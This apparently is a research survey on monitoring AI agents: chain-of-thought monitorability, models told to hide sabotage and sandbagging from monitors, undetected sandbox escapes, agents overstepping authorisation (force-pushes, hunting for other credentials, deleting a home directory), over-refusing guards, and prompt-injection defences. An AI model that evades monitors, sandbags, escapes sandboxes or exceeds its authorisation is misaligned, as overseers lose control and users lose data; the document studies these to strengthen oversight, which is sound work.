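In each test, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. The tests come in three types:

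- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process:** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that needs a certain theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** The researchers can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

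The score, called g-mean², combines the two kinds of error. In its basic form:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate scores 81%, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint accounts for only 40 of those 60 percentage points, so when the hint is present, even a perfect monitor should attribute only about two thirds of these wrong answers to it.

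Random variation can also look like an effect. OpenAI samples each version of a problem 30 times, and if a hint does nothing, roughly half of the problems will still appear to show a small rise. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. This changed one of OpenAI's earlier results. In a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), monitorability had seemed to drop late in one model's training. The new method showed that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being marked down for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

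### What the first measurements found

Besides the large advantage from reading the reasoning, OpenAI's December 2025 tests found that longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor.

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the research group METR had agents try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the difference. Monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was less room for improvement.

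When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the outcome seemed to depend on how its *time horizon* (METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete) compared with the agent's. This is a problem for monitoring actions alone, because a developer's newest agent is likely to be at least as capable as the monitor.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model score written reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The reasoning of several leading models on difficult benchmarks scored well. The method is convenient because it doesn't require knowing whether the model misbehaved. But a clear and complete argument would score well even if it had nothing to do with why the model chose its answer. Emmons and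 colleagues present the method as a supplement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gave one monitor only the reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything. The monitor that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that saw everything also generally scored lower on Astra, while the one that saw only actions and outputs scored higher. The two monitors that could see the reasoning still did substantially better than the one that couldn't.

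Most of the fall happened because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were sometimes empty. In three tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, which suggests that Astra's reasoning is often informative when it is long enough.

In two other tests, length didn't explain the gap. One added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning seemed to give independent grounds for them. A method like that of Emmons and colleagues could easily give such reasoning a good score.

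The higher score for reading only actions reflects a real improvement in just some of the tests. In one test, both models stole confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. In two others, OpenAI attributed the gain to monitor errors on Sol's work. The improvement was real in two tests, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

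OpenAI also measures *controllability*, or how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, it described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

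### When OpenAI told Astra to hide

In a further set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and, in most of them, to keep this from the monitor. OpenAI removed these instructions from the record before the monitor read it:

| What Astra was to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that read the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, with no mention of monitoring | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
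| Attack the decoy, after a message that a monitor would read the reasoning | Missed some | Caught every successful attack |
| Secretly sabotage a replica of OpenAI's own services | Missed substantially more than with Sol | Missed almost nothing |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and hide it | Recall below 11%, against nearly 100% for Sol | Recall close to zero |
| Do badly on coding tasks, and hide it | Recall of zero | Recall of 2.1% |

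The monitor in the last two rows of the right-hand column was the first stage of OpenAI's production system, which looks for misbehaviour in general, while the monitors in the first three rows were better suited to their tests. Even so, the difference between the attacks and the sandbagging makes sense, because an attack is visible in the actions, but a wrong answer looks the same whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Reasoning is most valuable when the actions don't reveal intent, but Astra could keep signs of sandbagging out of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

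The right-hand column also makes OpenAI's real defences look slightly stronger than they are. When OpenAI tested its production system on the sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority level, which alerts the security team at once.

In a more encouraging test, OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and told it to solve them secretly during a coding task. The monitor that read everything caught it every time. OpenAI takes this to mean that Astra can't disguise reasoning as unrelated text, and that it can probably evade monitors only on tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down.

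*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disputes the second step. It argues that a model could work out the difficult but innocent parts of a task in writing and leave out the incriminating part, much as someone plotting a revolution could use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only train schedules. The objection seems right, because the maths test rules out hidden reasoning only where the reasoning itself reveals the task, and the monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths.

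OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. Such tests measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do, and in most of OpenAI's other tests Astra respected restrictions better than Sol. But the fall in the ordinary tests occurred without any such instruction. In the second row of the table, OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy but not to hide the attack, and Astra wrote much less reasoning simply because it knew about the monitor. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* listed as an open question whether models that know about monitoring would become harder to monitor. Astra seems to become harder to monitor only sometimes, since the same kind of message about monitoring made little difference in the sandbagging test on dangerous knowledge.

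Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol also depends on its written reasoning. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. It judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less there could get fewer flags for the same conduct. Tests of actions don't have this weakness. Sol went after a decoy it hadn't been told to attack in 55.4% of attempts at some very hard security problems, while Astra never did.

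### The UK institute's report

In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues published what UK AISI had learned from testing models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

The institute first measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down its working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six. A preliminary version of this measurement in Astra's system card gave 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, with a warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Even a smaller jump would matter, because the argument that a model must write down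 its plans applies only to tasks too hard to do without writing.

Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by explicitly instructing the models, and has no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In the third measurement, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model tested, which the institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

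The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of all runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of the total. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. For these reasons, 45% shouldn't be read as a rate for real use, but it still counts against the view that monitors should ignore the reasoning and watch the actions, as auto mode does. OpenAI found that Astra's actions had become easier to monitor, while the institute found that other recent models evaded a monitor that read only actions. The trend may differ between developers or between tests. Either way, a developer who stops reading the reasoning can't assume that the actions will be enough.

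In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, the other three findings may not carry over to ordinary work.

### Why the text becomes less informative

One known cause is grading the reasoning during training. Heavy pressure from such grading taught the model in the Baker experiment to hide its cheating, so OpenAI has a policy against it. In 2026, a new automated check showed that the company had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two mini models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. This could happen if, for example, a grader that should score only the final answer receives the whole transcript and marks the model down for something in its reasoning.

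OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in these models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. This is mildly reassuring about small amounts of accidental grading, but it doesn't show how much is safe. OpenAI still expects that enough grading would damage monitorability.

Avoiding direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning may not be enough to ensure that the reasoning shows what the model intends. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its reasoning, and that changes in the model's design don't explain its greater control over what it writes there. OpenAI has found that this control rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, and it is still investigating why.

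*Astra is hard to monitor* gives two reasons to doubt that greater capability fully explains the fall. The fall is larger than earlier trends would predict, and an earlier OpenAI paper found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during that training. The commentary suggests two other possible causes. One is *recurrent depth*, a design in which a model passes its internal numbers through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, which lets it do more without writing text. Astra uses a little of this, and OpenAI believes the effect is minimal. The other is training data, which may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

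OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It found that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. But if better prediction alone makes written reasoning less necessary, part of the decline in monitorability comes from progress itself, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

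The cause matters because a developer can undo a design choice or filter its training data, but is unlikely to make its next model less capable so that a monitor can follow the reasoning.

### Reading internal states instead

A monitor can read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works, instead of its text. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations for many examples labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a weight to each number. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

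*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from UK AISI, describes linear probes as starting to enter production for some uses. It describes more advanced tools as useful for experimental audits but not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading, however. The forum post *Rogue AI Agents* describes probes that predict an agent's tool calls and their risks. The results were promising, although some kinds of risk were hard to tell apart. The probes relied partly on signals related to password changes and account permissions. The text the agent is reading may also mention those subjects, so a probe might only be detecting the mention of a password. A text monitor could do the same, and such a probe would not help when the text looks harmless.

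Whether probes are better than text monitors depends on how many harmful actions they catch that a good text monitor misses, and how many false alarms they add. Comparing average accuracy won't settle this. A cheap probe that finds only what the text already shows could still save money as a first filter, but it couldn't make up for written reasoning that has stopped being informative.

Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about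 the activations.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward it for making its descriptions true or readable. Because a description can sound plausible and be wrong, Anthropic's researchers checked their findings with other methods. Such checks are practical in an audit but much harder when a monitor has seconds to decide.

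Anthropic now considers this work urgent because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

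Developers could also train models to report their own misbehaviour in what researchers call *confessions*. *Loss of Oversight* reports that many of its experts thought honesty training could become central to oversight with enough effort, but most such methods are at an early stage. The main difficulty is knowing whether a model that confesses in training will also confess in unfamiliar situations.

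Customers of a commercial model have fewer options because they usually can't read its activations. They may not see much of its reasoning either. When UK AISI tested Astra through the ordinary user service, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated security tasks.

### A measurement that would settle it

None of these results shows how much the reasoning helps with real misbehaviour, and neither does OpenAI's record of monitoring its own coding agents. A direct test would compare detection with and without reasoning on the same real incidents:

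1. Collect confirmed incidents from ordinary use, along with a large sample of harmless work.
2. Run the same monitor on each record twice, once with the reasoning and once without.
3. Set the alarm threshold so that both versions have the same false alarm rate on the harmless work.
4. Count the incidents that only one version catches.
5. Repeat the comparison for every new generation of models.

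The choice of incidents could easily bias the result. If a company found most of them by reading the reasoning, the version with the reasoning will look better than it is. The incidents should instead come from sources such as user complaints, security logs and visible damage. Sandbagging would still be underrepresented because it leaves little trace, so testing for it would also require artificial tests.

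If developers upgrade the monitor along with the agent, a better monitor could hide a decline in how much the agent's reasoning reveals. Running last year's monitor alongside the new one would separate the monitor's improvement from any change in the reasoning.

Sixty incidents could be enough for the test. Suppose the version of the monitor that sees the reasoning catches 12 that the other version misses, and misses three that the other catches. If the reasoning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Anthropic collected nearly 60 incidents for its test of auto mode, so collecting that many is feasible. If the gap shrank from one generation of models to the next, developers would learn that the reasoning was no longer worth what they give up to preserve it.

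## How a monitor decides what the user authorised

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposes a *force-push*. This Git command replaces a branch's history on the server and can erase colleagues' changes. A monitor can easily recognise that the command is dangerous, but it is much harder to decide whether the developer's instruction allows it.

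A monitor needs to see the user's request, because the request sets the limits and a general policy can't settle them in advance. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) showed this with agents that search for security holes in other people's systems, where the user's request says which machines and data are off limits. Five professional security testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and, by majority vote, judged 7.7% to be outside those limits. Eight models then judged the same calls. When the models had only a general policy, seven of the eight caught almost none of the violations. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%.

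The judgement was still difficult. The model with 94% recall flagged 19% of all calls, and most of those flags were wrong. The best F1 score was 66%, while the testers averaged 78% when scored against the majority of their colleagues. The testers disagreed on about 12% of the calls, so some of a monitor's errors will be on calls that competent people also disagree about.

### Five questions to ask about an action

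Anthropic tells its monitor to check whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. A monitor can apply that test by working through five questions:

1. What did the user say? A question is not an instruction, though agents sometimes treat it as one. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 went beyond answering them about twice as often as the next of the three models tested.
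2. What did the agent choose for itself? In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The user had asked for the report to go to the drive, and the public site was Claude's idea.
3. How far does the action reach? In another incident, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account.
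4. Can anyone undo it? *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care about this as well as about whether the action matches what they wanted.
5. Does an earlier approval cover it? A user who approved one force-push an hour ago has not necessarily approved the next.

In the pull request case, the user asked for tidying and the agent chose the force-push. Many developers tidy their own branches this way, so the answer probably depends on the third question. The command is fairly safe if nobody else has worked on the branch, but the agent should ask first if colleagues have added changes.

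The answers also affect one another, since a clear instruction can justify an action that a vague one can't. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the Codex monitor can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Anthropic also allows this for many actions, but not for those it classes as hard denies.

### Two cases from Anthropic's incident log

In the "cancel my job" case, the agent guessed which job the user meant and tried to delete it. In another incident, an agent got an access error partway through a task and began searching settings files and environment variables (values that programs read from the system) for other access tokens. The five questions give these answers:

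| Question | "Cancel my job" | Search for other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user say? | To cancel a job, without naming it | To do the task, with nothing about other tokens |
| What did the agent choose? | Which job to cancel | To look for another way in |
| How far does it reach? | Perhaps to a colleague's work | To whatever the new token can open |
| Can anyone undo it? | They can restart the job, but may lose its progress | It depends on what the agent does with the token |
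| Does an earlier approval cover it? | No | No, permission to use one token doesn't extend to others |

Anthropic's monitor should block both actions, though for different reasons. The user did authorise a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel. Asking the user one question would resolve this. A program could help by checking who owns the job, but if the user has three jobs running, ownership doesn't show which one they meant.

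The token search has no such partial authorisation. The system had refused access, and a token the agent finds may belong to a different task. This case is easier for a monitor to judge because a general rule covers it. OpenAI also lists probing for credentials as something its monitor should block.

Lim and Neo tested a similar case. The user asked the agent to push some code, the server rejected the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in one to six of 100 sessions. That rate is low, but a company that runs thousands of such sessions a day would see it happen many times.

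### When evidence only resembles consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor had detected the danger but accepted apparent approval without checking whether it covered everything the action would affect. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" or had approved a similar action earlier.

This analysis may rest on very few cases. If Anthropic examined only the nine or so misses from its test on real overeager actions, a majority could mean as few as five cases. The pattern is still plausible, and it agrees with the poor results Ji and colleagues got on vague requests.

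Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the monitor's prompt, but each change made the monitor worse overall. A monitor that requires explicit permission for each detail will block many things that users want.

Showing the monitor more of the session may not help either. Caldwell and colleagues gave their judges the agent's earlier tool calls as well as the request, and at least six of the eight then caught fewer violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 81% to 43%, although a larger share of its flags were correct. Recall for GLM-5.2, an open model, rose from 79% to 87%. Recall may have fallen in the other judges because the history included earlier violations, which a judge could take as a sign that such calls were acceptable. Caldwell and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they ran each combination only once.

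Clearer requests are a more promising remedy. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. In one task, a user asked the agents to tidy a folder, and three of the four tested deleted a file that held the only copy of some live passwords.

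Those figures measure agents, but *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that stating the scope helps monitors too. A request such as "delete my local branches that are older than a year, and leave the server alone" gives both the agent and the monitor definite limits to check against. A test whose prompts spell out the limits will therefore overstate how well a monitor would do on ordinary requests.

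People rarely write such requests, and agents don't always obey a clear limit. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, agents came across a file they had no permission to change. Once the project's standing instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing such protections, two of the three models stopped doing so, but Kimi K3 continued.

The software can also ask the user for whatever they left out. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing, went beyond what the user had authorised in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The range for the other three products was 5.4% to 27.7%. But asking interrupts the user more often, which auto mode is meant to avoid.

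Better monitoring also doesn't fix the agent's own mistakes. *SudoBench* (2026) tested agents on pairs of authorised and unauthorised requests. Even with full information about who had authorised what, the agents failed on average 37% to 39% of the authorised requests. An ideal check, which already knew the right answers, stopped every unauthorised call, but the agents still handled both requests correctly in only 63% of the pairs.

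### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions depends on the same judgement about consent. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured harm, from a reversible change on the user's own machine (0) to irreversible harm across a whole company (10), and a score of 7 or more counted as serious. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The rate of unrequested harm was higher with manual approval at every level of harm tested.

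The second scale is a strength of the design, because deleting a database is not a failure if the user asked for it. But the result is a share of *flagged* sessions, so it depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. In an invented example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag those ten plus 149 harmless sessions in manual mode, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag ten harmful sessions plus 407 harmless ones in auto mode, the rate is 2.4%, although both modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the systems more likely to flag a session.

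The grader could also share the monitor's weakness. Auto mode tends to let a dangerous action through when something in the session resembles consent. If the grader treats the same evidence as consent, it will label the action as one the user requested, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Checking a sample of the grades by hand would show how often this happens.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode. The comparison can therefore show that serious unrequested harm occurs in both modes, and it gives no sign that auto mode makes such harm more common. To learn whether auto mode reduces it, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and grade either all the sessions or a random sample.

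### Checking each step against the user's goal

Researchers had tried a simpler test before auto mode existed. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that a monitor should ask whether a step serves the user's task, instead of whether it is harmful. Their system was a defence against prompt injection, and it works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the user's goals from their messages.
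2. It also extracts every instruction in the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.
3. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, the system blocks the tool call or warns the agent, and reminds it of the user's goals.

A step can score well without completing the task. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free contributes to that goal, but sending the user's notes to a stranger doesn't, even if a web page contains an instruction to do so.

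Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack, according to *AgentDojo* (2024). *AgentSentry* (2026) later tested it again with a different mix of attacks:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Task Shield | Tasks completed when there was no attack, without and with Task Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
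| Jia and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% |
| *AgentSentry*, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 4.9% | 78.4% → 71.1% |
| *AgentSentry*, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 5.7% | 85.6% → 76.3% |

Both papers report a large drop in successful attacks, but their results differ on whether Task Shield helps or hurts useful work. The gain in the original GPT-4o test was four tasks out of 97, with one attempt at each, so it could be chance. The loss in the later paper is more believable because it also appeared with a third model, GPT-3.5. Task Shield can still help the user during attacks, since an agent that ignores the injection can finish its task. In the original test, GPT-4o completed 69.8% of its tasks under attack with Task Shield and 50.1% without it.

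In April 2025 Meta released a similar check, AlignmentCheck, as part of LlamaFirewall, its open-source set of defences for agents. A language model compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they diverge. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a user asks for a beach holiday under $2,000, and a travel site contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history elsewhere. AlignmentCheck should detect when the agent switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, before the agent sends anything.

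On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, according to *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025). Adding Meta's filter for malicious prompts cut the rate to 1.75%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, to 42.7%. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck had 83% recall and a 2.5% false alarm rate on a private set of attacks. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called the check "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

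Neither check is well suited to catching overeager actions. Deleting the shared branches contributes to "clean up old branches", and a force-push contributes to "clean up the PR", so Task Shield would probably give both a high score. The wrong job in the cluster might also pass. A relevance test works against an attacker whose aims have nothing to do with the user's, but an overeager agent shares the user's aim and goes too far in pursuing it.

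An attacker can also get past a relevance check. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes an agent that installs software because of a false claim. The installation serves the user's goal and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the action passes the check.

### What changed in 2026

Tests of these defences became harder. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on a small Qwen model against both fixed attacks and *adaptive* ones, in which the attacker sees what the agent does and revises the injection. On average, the best attack on each setup succeeded 21.7% of the time with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. One adaptive attack gave no command and described the malicious step as something a team had agreed at its morning meeting.

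RETA, He and colleagues' own method, trains the agent to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's task. Another model generates the attacks for this training and is given extra reward for producing new kinds of attack. After training, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on one small model and 3.8% on another. These are good results against a determined attacker, though each adaptive test used only 40 cases. The comparison left out Task Shield and AlignmentCheck, so it doesn't show whether RETA outperforms either. RETA also puts the check inside the agent, so the check lacks the independence of a separate monitor.

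*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that sees only the user's instruction and lists the actions the task should need. A verifier then blocks any tool that is not on the list and checks whether the details of each call fit the user's intent. An injection can't influence the list, because the planner never reads outside content. This isolation could cause trouble with a request like "complete my to-do list", because the planner can't know the tasks until the agent has opened the to-do list.

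Progress on telling useful instructions from irrelevant ones is less clear. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that came across both kinds while working. Task Shield cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed irrelevant instructions to 7% and barely changed its overall score, but it brought no such benefit with two other models. The paper concludes that current defences largely fail to keep agents to the task.

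The 2026 methods are therefore better at resisting injections, but there is little evidence that they recognise overreach. *ScopeJudge* comes closer to that problem because its judges must decide whether an action stays within the user's limits, but their best F1 score is only 66%.

### How authority gets lost between agents

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old branches, but ask me before you touch the server". The agent passes the work to a second agent with the instruction "delete the old branches", which leaves out the restriction on the server. *MasDrift* (2026) describes this pattern, in which agents pass on the goal at every hand-over but weaken and then drop the user's restrictions.

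It also describes a real case from July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a second agent working for the first deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

Anthropic's monitor checks delegated work when one agent hands it to another and again when the results come back. It can block the handover, but it can only attach a warning to the results. The warning may stop the first agent from relying on work corrupted by a prompt injection. The warning can't undo damage the second agent has already done, so the monitor also has to catch harmful actions while that agent is working.

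At hand-over, a lost restriction is harder for the monitor to detect than an added instruction, such as "and email the results to this address", because the loss leaves nothing suspicious in the new text. The monitor has to compare that text with the user's original words and notice what is missing.

A program can do this comparison if the limits are in a form it can read. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each agent holds a grant that lists what it may do, and it can pass on only a narrower one. In simplified notation:

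```
allow hand-over only if
  purpose(new)       is within  purpose(old)
  data(new)          is within  data(old)
  operations(new)    is within  operations(old)
  destinations(new)  is within  destinations(old)
  depth(new)         <          depth(old)
```

Depth limits how many more times agents can delegate the work. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the result to the user or to internal systems. It can give a second agent permission to format the summary for the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the program refuses the hand-over before the second agent starts.

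*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits for the whole chain of agents, including one on irreversible effects and one on the total damage their actions could do. The surrounding software tracks the totals, and no agent can raise a limit. These limits address the risk that checking agents separately could miss the combined effect of steps that each seem acceptable alone.

These programs can preserve a limit only after someone has written it down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a request such as "triage these tickets" gives a goal but doesn't specify which operations, recipients or time period it covers. A model usually has to fill in those details, and it can misread the user just as a monitor can. If the first grant for "clean up old branches" allows deletion on the server, every later agent can stay within its grant and still delete the shared branches.

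## Monitors that are too general or too narrow

A monitor that is given the user's exact request can still apply the wrong standard. Suppose a company forbids its agents from deleting anything on its shared servers. A content guard that checks for violence, hate and weapons would let an agent delete Git branches there, because the command involves none of these. A rule that blocks the usual Git command for deleting a branch on a server would miss a Python script that deletes the same branches another way.

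The content guard in this example is too general. A monitor that judges everything by broad categories of harm misses breaches that only the local policy forbids, and it blocks legitimate specialist work that resembles harm, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses. The Git rule is too narrow. A monitor that matches particular tools, phrases or past incidents raises few false alarms, but it misses the same harm in another form.

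An accuracy score doesn't show whether a monitor is too general or too narrow. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and gpt-4.1-mini 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 25%. Both models are old, but newer ones can differ in the same way.

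### Content guards outside their categories

The shell command `rm -rf /` tells a computer to delete every file it can reach. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that Llama Guard's verdict on this command would depend on the surrounding text, because the guard moderates content and does not assess whether an action can be undone.

Yang didn't test this, but *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several content guards with a list of 22 fixed patterns and with its own tool, also called CARE. The tool works out what a command does and which files it touches, and asks a language model only about unclear cases. The test set had 549 shell commands, 220 of them dangerous.

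| Monitor | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| List of 22 patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed most of the dangerous commands. IBM's Granite Guardian caught most of them but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones. In a separate test on 300 ordinary tasks, Granite Guardian blocked 131 legitimate commands, and the share of tasks completed fell from 57% to 37%.

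Liu and colleagues used these guards outside their intended purpose and ran each one with its developer's standard prompt. This put gpt-oss-safeguard at a disadvantage, because it is meant to follow whatever policy the operator writes. A policy about shell commands might have raised its score a lot. The test therefore shows the danger of using a content guard unchanged on an agent's actions, but it is weaker evidence of what these models could do with better instructions.

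Guards with fixed categories also do badly on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a monitor can tell when a web-browsing agent has broken the policy supplied with its task. *LPG* reports F1 scores of 35% for ShieldGemma-9B and 60% for Llama Guard 3, compared with 77% and 78% for two guards that read the policy.

Even a guard trained on agents' actions can classify too much as unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) categorizes the mistakes of one such guard. In about a quarter of the guard's false alarms, the agent had come across something suspicious and handled it safely. In another fifth, the agent had merely worked badly, for example by planning inefficiently.

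### Tests of over-blocking

Researchers have measured over-blocking for some years. The best-known test, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" used to mean stopping a computer process (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that the over-refusal score uses only the safe ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, also tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

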